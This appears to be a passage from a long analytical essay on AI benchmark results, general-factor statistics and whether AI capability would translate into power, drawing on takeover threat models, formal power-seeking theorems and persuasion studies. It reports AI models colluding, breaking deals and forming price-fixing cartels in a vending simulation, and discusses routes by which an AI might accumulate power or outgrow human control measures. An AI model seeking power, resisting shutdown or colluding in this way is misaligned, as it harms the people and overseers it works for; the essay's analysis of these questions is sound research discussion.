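Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that test-takers have not seen before. The latest version, which he introduced in March (Chollet, 2026), consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, relying only on basic notions such as objects. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%.

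That gap closed within months. In the spring, two leading models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Scores also rose on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, in an annual contest for systems that run on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports a winning score of 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier.

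The models have also become efficient in terms of the number of actions they take. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. However, the number of actions does not account for what a model learned before the test, as Chollet's 2019 measure was meant to do.

Scores on this benchmark depend heavily on the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard software, which passes on only the notes the model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With software that also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent is the model together with its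 software, so Astra's two scores belong to different agents.

ARC Prize doesn't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI. Its games have fixed rules, no randomness and a definite end, unlike most real-world situations.

### Easy questions with no room for error

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The top five of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

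Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure requires a model to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The top five models averaged 86% on it. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 answers right only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra had that single-try accuracy but scored 92.4%, because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly.

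The researchers kept a question only if at least one of several models had failed it, and kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. These figures therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. Although the selection favoured people, their individual answers to the original questions were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than the best models' accuracy on a single try.

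A reader who saw only one of these late-2026 results could conclude that AI had matched people or that it still failed at most paid projects, and either conclusion would be correct for the tasks tested.

### Whether the rankings change

Model rankings are more stable than the scores themselves. On Humanity's First Exam, switching from one try to the stricter measure lowers every score, in some cases by more than 40 points, but only two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking of 18 clearly swap places.

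Changing the weights of the exam's four categories wouldn't affect first place either, because GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest strict score in three categories and ties for the highest in the fourth. The weights do affect the lower ranks. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scores 93.3% on mathematical and algorithmic questions and 47.9% on visual ones, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 83.3% and 62.4%. If only these two categories counted, Hydrogen would rank above Fable whenever the mathematical and algorithmic category weighed more than 1.45 times as much as the visual one.

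Switching to an entirely different benchmark is a harder test. The following table gives published results for four models on three benchmarks. The figures come from Anthropic, Kelly and colleagues, and ARC Prize, which lists a single score for all versions of GPT-6.

| Model | Remote Labor Index | Humanity's First Exam, strict measure | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 73.7% | 93.8% |
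| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 63.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 83.4% | 95.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 49.7% | 90.0% |

The three Claude models finish in the same order on all three benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra comes third on paid work and first on the other two. Its third place means little, because the margin of half a percentage point is about one project. But Fable 5.2 completed roughly twice as many projects as Astra, so its lead over Astra is real. Astra's ten-point lead on Humanity's First Exam is less certain, because chance could produce a gap nearly that large with 136 groups of questions.

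The grading method can also change which system leads. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graders use a list of criteria. On the same benchmark's Elo scale, which rates systems by comparing their work in pairs, Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785.

Rank correlation measures how closely two tests agree on the order of a set of models. It is 1 when the orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. Between the strict measure on Humanity's First Exam and ARC-AGI-2, it is about 0.92 for the 14 models with an identifiable score on both. Between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, it is about 0.89 for 19 models, although ARC-AGI-3 scores range from 0.17% to 100%. Both samples include small, cheap models alongside the most powerful ones, which makes agreement easier because even an imprecise test can tell them apart.

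### How correlation protects a ranking

Two tests are positively correlated if agents that do well on one tend to do well on the other. When many tests are correlated, the choice among them matters less, because every selection measures many of the same differences between agents.

Suppose two sets of ten tests have no test in common. Each test's scores have a variance of 1, and any two tests, from the same set or different sets, have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of a set's total score is the sum of its ten variances and the 90 correlations between ordered pairs of different tests, or 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55. The covariance between the two totals is the sum of the 100 correlations between a test in one set and a test in the other, or 100 × 0.5 = 50. The correlation between the totals is therefore 50/55, or about 0.91.

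If the totals follow a normal distribution, two sets with this correlation agree about 86% of the time on which of two randomly chosen agents is better. If the tests are uncorrelated, the totals are too, and the sets agree half the time.

Moving from one set to the other is the largest possible change of distribution, since it moves all of the weight. The earlier limit on how far an average can change when a fraction δ of the weight moves is therefore not useful here. If scores on the two sets are correlated, the ranking can stay mostly the same, but the scores themselves may rise or fall because one set may be harder than the other.

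With more tests, totals from different sets can correlate strongly even when the individual tests correlate weakly. If the average correlation between tests is 0.1, totals from two sets of ten tests correlate at about 0.53, and totals from two sets of 100 correlate at about 0.92.

These results depend on tests correlating across the two sets as well as within them. If tests within each set correlate at 0.5 but tests from different sets correlate at only 0.1, the covariance falls to 10 and the totals correlate at 10/55, or about 0.18. An AI's rank on a well-correlated group of benchmarks may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank in environments unlike any of them, and more testing within the group cannot show whether it is.

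### A general factor in AI systems

Psychologists have found correlations of this kind in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. He explained much of the variation by a single general factor, g. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, points out that such correlations depend on the population tested as well as on the tests, so researchers can't assume that a factor found in people will also appear in machines.

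Hernández-Orallo examined 23 programs in a 2015 competition for general video game players. The programs played five levels of each of 49 games, for a total of 245 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was only 0.106, and more than 40% of the correlations were not positive. Different programs excelled at different games, and he concluded that even the best were not really general-purpose players.

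His second experiment tested 400 randomly generated programs in 256 small artificial worlds. Each world was a row of cells containing 0s and 1s that changed according to a fixed rule. A program could move along the row and change cells, and it earned rewards for having 1s nearby. The average correlation between programs' rewards in different worlds was 0.125, even though nobody had designed the programs to be good at anything.

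This happened because all the worlds had the same goal, so a program that kept writing 1s did fairly well in most of them. When Hernández-Orallo rewarded 0s instead of 1s in half of the worlds and let the programs observe their rewards, the average correlation fell to 0.004 with 256 programs. A general factor can therefore appear or disappear with the choice of goals, which in Legg and Hutter's framework is part of the choice of environments.

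Recent language models show much stronger evidence of a general factor than the game-playing programs do. Across the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested, the correlations between strict scores in the exam's four categories average about 0.87, and a single dimension accounts for roughly 90% of the variation in the four scores. However, the four categories cover a narrower range of tasks than the 49 games.

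The average correlation drops to about 0.54 among the nine best models. Nine models are too few for a precise estimate, but Spearman found a similar difference in people. In one of his analyses, the average correlation was 0.78 in a group of low ability and 0.47 in a group of normal ability. One statistical explanation that Hernández-Orallo discusses is that when the members of a group differ less in overall ability, their specific strengths account for more of the differences between them. Whatever the cause, a ranking of the leading models depends more on the choice of tasks than a ranking of all the models does.

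### Why the factor is hard to interpret

A strong general factor doesn't show that the models have a single underlying capacity, because differences in training budgets can also produce such a factor. A company that spends more on training an AI can buy more computing power and more data on every subject. Its model will then improve in mathematics, vision and writing together, even if these skills have little to do with one another.

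The models are also less independent than a sample of people. All 18 in Kelly and colleagues' study come from three companies, and developers use similar data and designs. The models even share particular weaknesses. In one group of four nearly identical questions about space, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three caused few errors. Agents with a different design or history might not show the same correlations, just as the programs from 2015 did not.

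Developers also tailor their systems to the benchmarks. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system built around a freely available model. For each benchmark, one version of the system had additional training by reinforcement learning. The system tests its guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, slightly more than the 72.44% that ARC Prize lists for Claude Sonnet 5.5, although the test conditions differ. Frieder did not train it on the test games, so it had to work out their rules during the test. But its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a freelance project or a question about a photograph.

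When developers work to raise scores on one benchmark, they can weaken its correlation with the others. But if every large developer works on all the well-known benchmarks, the correlations among them can grow stronger without any change in performance on tasks that nobody measures. The observed correlations are therefore better evidence about popular benchmarks than about environments in general.

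Task selection has a similar effect. A benchmark needs tasks with clear answers, or at least work that a judge can assess in a reasonable time. This favours brief, self-contained tasks. Kelly and colleagues use single questions without tools, ARC-AGI-3 uses games with fixed rules, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out interaction with people. Scores on tasks that share these features may correlate more strongly with each other than with performance in long, open-ended activities that involve opponents.

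Oldenburg and colleagues explain why the same scores don't settle the dispute between realists and pluralists. Realists take g to reflect one real capacity, while pluralists consider it a useful construct that may not correspond to anything in nature. Realists see improvement across many benchmarks as progress toward general intelligence, and pluralists see it as evidence that developers have optimised for tests people care about. Many benchmarks, including Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, fall between the two positions because they distinguish separate fields and then combine them into one ranking.

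A single score can still be useful even if the pluralists are right that intelligence is not one ability. Predicting which of two similar models will do better on a new but similar test requires only that scores be correlated, whatever the reason. A single score is therefore a reasonable summary of language models' performance over a limited range of tasks, but this justification is statistical and holds only for a particular population of models and set of tasks.

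It is much weaker when the population includes both people and AI. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people were most accurate on visual questions, at 84%, and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic ones, at 76%. The models had the opposite pattern, with 83% on visual questions and 98% on mathematical ones. The two groups answered different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. Across 19 finer categories, human and model accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models. Giving more weight to deduction or to counting would therefore move people and models in opposite directions, even where it barely changed the models' order.

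## Whether power among humans depends on few or many kinds of environment

Scores on popular benchmarks don't establish how well an AI would do in the situations that decide who gets their way in human affairs. Power here means the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, including against opposition. Some writers think that power comes from abilities that help almost everywhere. Others think it depends on something much narrower, but "narrow" can mean several things, and an argument that power is narrow in one sense often fails for another.

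### Three meanings of "narrow"

The claim that power among humans depends on few kinds of environment could mean that struggles for power make up a tiny part of all computable environments. This is true, since all such struggles so far have taken place on one planet, under one set of physical laws, among members of a single species that uses language. But everything else people do is also a tiny part of all computable environments, so we can infer little from this about what it takes to succeed.

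A second meaning is that power requires only a few skills. If power came entirely from public speaking and judging character, the people best at those two skills would hold it, however bad they were at everything else.

The third meaning is that power depends on local knowledge and position. A party official may know which delegates owe each other favours, and may also control the agenda of the meeting where they vote. The official would lose both advantages by moving to another country.

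The second and third meanings can lead to different answers. Poker takes only a few skills, but they work at any table. Running a family farm takes dozens of skills, as well as ownership of the land and years of experience with its soil.

Struggles for power could be a tiny part of all computable environments even if they drew on many skills and those skills were portable. This would be the case if power came from a general ability to learn, plan and persuade that worked equally well in business and war, and in cities as different as Lagos and Lima.

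Only the last two meanings would imply a limit on an AI. Developers already train AI on data from this planet, so it doesn't matter that most computable environments are not found here. If power requires a few particular skills, an AI could score highly on a general measure of intelligence and still lack them. If power requires local knowledge and position, even a very capable AI would have to acquire these before its abilities gave it much power.

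### Why a general score settles nothing

Suppose the environments that decide power have a total weight of 0.001 in Υ. One agent has an average value of 0.9 inside this class and 0.3 outside it, and another has 0.2 inside and 0.5 outside. Their scores are

0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.3 ≈ 0.30

0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0.5 ≈ 0.50.

The second agent has the higher Υ, but the first does far better in the class of environments where power is at stake. The first would have the higher Υ only if that class had more than about 22% of the weight.

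We can also infer almost nothing about success inside the class from a high Υ. An agent could fail completely there and still score 0.999. Any higher score guarantees some success inside the class, but only a score of at least 0.9995 guarantees an average of 0.5 there.

A general score could still be a useful guide if success inside the class of environments were correlated with success outside it, as language models' scores on different benchmarks are. But the formula for Υ does not establish such a correlation. Legg's suggestion of a reference machine that favours human environments would not establish one either, because someone would first have to know which human environments determine who gains power.

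### Many activities that share abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" in *Superintelligence* (2014): improving AI systems, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He thought that an AI that excelled at improving AI systems could use that skill to acquire the others.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses a similar list. He is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy.

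Carlsmith attributes people's control over their surroundings to a loose cluster of abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, experimenting and cooperating, combined with the culture and technology they inherit. These abilities help with every activity on both lists. If a chemist learning from failed experiments uses the same ability as a general learning from lost battles, an AI that gets better at chemistry should also get better at war.

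Many routes to power are also harder to block than a few. If an AI has a 20% chance of success on each of six independent routes, its chance of succeeding on at least one is about 74%. If a single defence determined whether all six succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 20%. Success on one route can also open others. For example, an AI could use money to buy computing power and run more copies of itself, which could earn more money.

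However, a long list of activities that lead to power does not prove that they require the same abilities. A hospital needs surgeons, accountants and cooks, but that doesn't mean one person could do all three jobs. If any one activity is enough to gain power, a specialist could gain it too, so the length of the list doesn't show that power requires generality.

Carlsmith mentions two facts that weaken the simple story that the more intelligent species takes control. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and a single human without education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human agents are groups equipped with technology, such as countries and companies. Carlsmith replies that AI systems could also form groups and use or invent technology, possibly better than people can.

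### Strategy in a chaotic world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, but doubt that this would make it a much better leader. They base their argument on the difference between short-term goals, whose results someone can evaluate on their own merits, and long-term goals, whose results appear only after years of following a strategy. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Increasing a company's value over the next decade is a long-term goal.

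They expect greater intelligence to help less and less as the goal becomes more distant, because the world is chaotic. In a chaotic system, small errors grow quickly. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, a forecaster who measures the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely can predict about 20 days further ahead, because it takes about ten doublings for the error to grow a thousandfold. A millionfold improvement adds only about 40 days. Beyond some point, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule such as assuming average weather for the season.

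Barak and Edelman use this argument to answer Bostrom's list. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are work for engineers, scientists and managers, so an AI could excel at all three without leading a company or a country. Improvements in AI may depend more on hardware than on cleverer programs. They are sceptical about social manipulation, pointing out that a large advantage in intelligence doesn't help much in persuading a dog to give up a bone. They expect chaos to matter most in strategic planning.

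Their evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests, expressed in standard deviations above the mean.

| Occupation | Average score above the mean | Annual earnings in Swedish kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of companies with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Heads of companies with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Heads of companies with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
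| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

The heads of the largest companies earn three times as much as doctors but have lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability to process information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

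That standard is too strict. Suppose the heads of large companies average three standard deviations above the mean in power, and that power and test scores follow a joint normal distribution. An average test score 0.85 standard deviations above the mean then implies a correlation of about 0.28. Leaders would average three standard deviations above the mean in test scores only if the correlation were perfect. The table is therefore consistent with a modest connection between intelligence and power. Scores also rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence helps people reach the top positions or keep them. The data cover only the human range, so they can't show what an ability far outside it would do.

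Barak and Edelman also point to leaders who succeeded in one organisation and failed in a similar one, such as Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT. This supports the third meaning of "narrow", because Jobs presumably had the same skills at both companies.

The strongest part of their case is that an AI seeking power would compete against people who have their own AI for tasks such as writing software and finding security flaws. They imagine two companies, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers. To win, the first company must be better at setting long-term strategy, since the two are equal in everything else.

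One reader of the essay objected that an AI needs to find only one strategy that gives it a significant advantage, so the argument would have to rule out every such strategy. The objection is right if the question is whether an AI could ever outplay people, but Barak and Edelman claim only that long-term strategy is not where AI has the greatest advantage. Another reader denied that scientists and engineers have only short-term goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If AI can carry out long scientific programmes, the distinction between engineers and leaders is much less clear.

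Chaos also limits prediction more than it limits control. A sailor can't forecast the wind three weeks ahead but can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails. An AI that noticed changes sooner and responded faster could gain an advantage over a long contest without long-range forecasts, by making many short-term decisions slightly better than its opponent's. Barak and Edelman expect AI to be good at such short-term decisions.

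### Power as distinct from intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the property to study is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They attribute human power to the use of tools rather than to raw intelligence. They consider "superintelligence" incoherent once one separates what a system can do from the power it has.

An AI can therefore become more capable without gaining power, if people keep control of what it may do. Narayanan and Kapoor list several means of control, including audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and giving a system only the access it needs. For example, a system that can write a perfect contract but has no authority to sign it cannot bind its owner. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method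 from building products that use it, and both from the later stages in which people adopt the products and adapt to them.

If people became powerful by making and using tools, an AI system that made and used tools better could become powerful in the same way. This is essentially Carlsmith's reply to the appeal to tools. The dispute between Chollet and Yudkowsky over civilisation and the brain depended on a similar point. Limiting a system's access is a better safeguard, but it lasts only as long as people choose to maintain it.

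Competition could gradually weaken that choice. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects chief executives to leave most of their big decisions to AI. People would then keep their positions while AI did most of the work of running companies. An executive who lost money every time they overruled the AI would have formal power but little practical reason to use it. That power would still matter in a crisis, when the executive might accept a loss to regain control.

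Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a related argument about people in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He objects that if intelligence means achieving goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks power comes mostly from authority and from the trust that leads many people to cooperate. His main example is Donald Trump, whose power comes from heading a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate.

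Legg and Hutter's definition does not lead to the conclusion about Stalin, because it treats him as the agent and the party and the secret police as part of the environment. Υ would count the same agent's performance in countless environments without a party or secret police, and he might do badly in most of them. Patel's example still shows that success from one position is weak evidence of ability, and that ability may bring little power to someone in a poor position.

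Intelligence may matter more for groups than for individuals. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, which helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A reader replied that AI could remove the gap between individuals and groups. A physicist and a politician have different talents and aims, but thousands of copies of one AI could combine both talents and pursue the same goal. The copies would then cooperate with each other, but they would still need people's trust wherever humans controlled armies, courts or factories.

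### Opponents who adapt

An agent's success in gaining power depends on its opposition as well as its own abilities. Carlsmith notes that an AI skilled at hacking would face the computer defences of its own time rather than those of 2021. After a serious incident, governments might also pass laws, companies might recall products, and countries might sign agreements. He compares this to how countries such as the United States used less nuclear power because of nuclear accidents.

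Such responses can change which agent does better. Suppose one attacker has a single method that works 90% of the time, and another has five methods that each work 60% of the time. Once a method has been used twice, the defenders learn to counter it, and it then works only 10% of the time. In the first two rounds, the specialist expects 1.8 successes and the generalist 1.2. But the specialist has to keep using the same method, while the generalist switches to a new one every two rounds. After ten rounds, the specialist expects 2.6 successes and the generalist 6.

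Breadth is therefore an advantage in a long contest against opponents who adapt, even if only one method matters at any given moment. The specialist may do better in a short contest, since in this example the specialist is ahead for the first three rounds. A specialist who could gain a permanent advantage in those rounds would never face the improved defences.

Opponents may also move the contest to a different environment. A company that is losing customers to a cheaper rival may sue it or ask the government to regulate it. If an opponent could choose the environment, each agent would get its worst value, which was 0.1 for agent 1 and 0.4 for agent 2 in the earlier example with three environments. Real opponents have a more limited choice and may not know an agent's weaknesses, but any ability to move the contest makes those weaknesses matter more.

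Legg and Hutter's framework can represent all this, because an environment's response may depend on everything the agent has done. Testing is harder, because an agent's score against fixed opponents, or against opponents who have never seen its methods, measures its value in a different environment from the one it would face after a year of competition. The earlier proposals to test agents among evolving rivals addressed part of this problem, but human opponents also have laws, alliances and their own AI systems.

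### A formal definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave a mathematical definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In a Markov decision process, the standard kind of environment in reinforcement learning, the POWER of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the largest total discounted reward an agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over a distribution of goals, each of which assigns rewards to states. The first factor keeps the result finite as the discount parameter γ approaches 1.

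Υ holds the agent fixed and averages its performance over environments, including their goals. POWER holds the world and the agent's position in it fixed and averages over goals, assuming that the agent always acts optimally. POWER therefore measures how good a position is rather than how skilled an agent is.

For example, suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down permanently has no choices left, so its POWER is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in will pick the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4.

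These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If the only possible goal is to be shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for a result that would hold for most distributions.

Suppose one path leads to shutdown and another lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B. Each goal assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes in some order, so there are six possible goals. Shutdown has the highest reward under two of them. The second path is better under the other four, because A or B has the highest reward. The same is true for any three different rewards.

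The theorem generalises this example. Suppose the options on one path match some of the options on another after swapping the labels of certain states. Then, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, for any starting goal, at least as many of its relabelled versions favour the path with more options as favour the other. A similar theorem about POWER considers every relabelling of any distribution of goals whose rewards stay within fixed limits. In this sense, states with more options have more POWER for "most" distributions, though "most" guarantees only that at least as many relabelled distributions give these states more POWER as give them less.

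The theorems still depend on a choice of distribution, because they give every relabelling the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some relabelled goals may be more likely than others in practice, since designers try to give AI good goals. The no-free-lunch theorems rely on similar equal weights and face the same objection.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) uses an example to show that the share of goals favouring shutdown depends on what counts as a separate state. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has eight states and A and B are the only other outcomes, the highest reward falls in Dreamland for 80% of relabelled goals. With a single shutdown state, the highest reward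 fell outside shutdown for two-thirds of them. An intelligent agent might consider all eight states equally pointless, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what it will want.

Thorstad also argues that relabelling an agent's goals reveals little about the agent. If someone would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, we can swap those two values on paper, but this doesn't make it likely that their upbringing would have led them to prefer robbery. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the approach from perfect agents to trained ones, using simplifying assumptions about training. A core step is still to swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state. How likely training is to produce the swapped goal remains an empirical question.

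### What the theorems leave out

Even a correct theorem about POWER would not settle the dispute about narrowness, which is over how many skills it takes to reach and hold a powerful position. The theorem concerns how many goals such a position serves. Money, for example, is useful for a great many goals, but an heir can acquire it without any skill.

The results also cover only worlds with finitely many states, in which the agent sees everything and acts perfectly. They don't include other agents as such, which is the most important gap when the question is power over opponents. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which plan far ahead will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

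Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to achieve a goal, either. In one of their examples, a state that leaves three final outcomes open has a POWER of 3/4, and a state that leaves two of them open has a POWER of 2/3. But the first state is a detour on the way to those two outcomes, so an agent with a randomly chosen goal has a two-in-three chance of doing better by going to the less powerful state. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that such results are more likely to predict behaviour when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

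Assuming that agents act perfectly gives odd results for real agents. Some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but that doesn't mean you have the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best plans an agent knows.

In one example, an agent first goes left or right. Two outcomes on the left and one on the right are easy to find. Two more outcomes on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a perfect agent, which can choose among all five outcomes, has a POWER of 5/6. An agent that knows only the three easy outcomes has a POWER of 3/4, and one that acts at random has 1/2. The perfect agent keeps more options open by going right, but the agent with limited knowledge does so by going left.

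In this version of the formula, an agent can gain power by learning more about what it can do, as Bostrom and Carlsmith emphasise, or by moving to a better position, as Patel emphasises. How much each contributes depends on the world, so the formula cannot replace evidence about real contests.

### What each view predicts

All the views allow AI to do very well in mathematics and software, so success there isn't evidence for one over another. The views differ on how well AI would do in longer, less structured contests with people.

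| View | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many activities share abilities (Bostrom, Carlsmith) | As AI improves at research and engineering, it also improves at strategy, persuasion and hacking, including against unfamiliar opponents | Large gains in science and software with little change in strategy or persuasion |
| Long-term strategy gains little from intelligence (Barak and Edelman) | AI's lead shrinks as goals become more distant, and people with AI advisers keep up with AI acting alone | AI acting alone beats people with AI advisers over months or years |
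| Power depends on tools, access and position (Narayanan and Kapoor, Patel) | Results depend more on an AI's authority, resources and contacts than on which model it is | Better models reliably overcome a poor starting position |

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. If AI did clearly surpass people at both skills, this would weaken the claim that human performance is already near a limit, but it would not refute the claim about position, because an excellent forecaster may have no authority to act on a forecast.

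To separate skill from position, an experimenter would have to vary both. For example, a strong and a weak AI model could each run one business that starts with $10,000 and another that starts with $1 million and an established list of customers. If the strong model with $10,000 usually overtook the weak one with $1 million, skill would matter more than position in that market. The result would be more informative if the test gave competitors enough time to study the AI's methods and respond.

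## How AI performs in activities that bring power

Bostrom and Carlsmith list activities that they expect to bring power, including persuasion, business, strategy and research. Researchers have tested AI on parts of each, including forecasting, which is the part of strategy that is easiest to measure.

### Persuasion

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues studied AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). The study covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Supplying information was the most persuasive strategy, and conversations with more checkable claims changed people's minds more. The study did not determine whether AI could be more persuasive than skilled people.

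In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The table compares each group's effect with that of a chat about a non-political topic.

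| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

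AI lost its lead in persuasion only when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as little and as slowly as a debater. It then tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

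These results favour the view that many activities draw on the same abilities. The AI systems were general-purpose models told which strategy to use, and their advantage apparently came from producing information quickly. The results also seem to weaken Barak and Edelman's doubts about social manipulation, at least for short text conversations.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Giving a few pence to a well-known charity is a weak test of that prediction.

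Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. If a campaign had one such conversation with a tenth of all voters, average opinion months later would have shifted by only about 0.2 points. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test them.

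The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody argued the other side. In an election, a rival campaign could use the same AI to argue the opposite.

### Running a business

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to exploit it. The score is the average balance over five runs.

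In a business simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500, according to the news site Futurism. Andon Labs, the company behind the test, calculated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, roughly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. The simulation lets the agent make every business decision, so a lack of permission probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

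Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models ran competing vending machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. But newer models don't always do better. The news tracker Distill Intelligence lists a test in which Claude Fable 5 underperformed, although it formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

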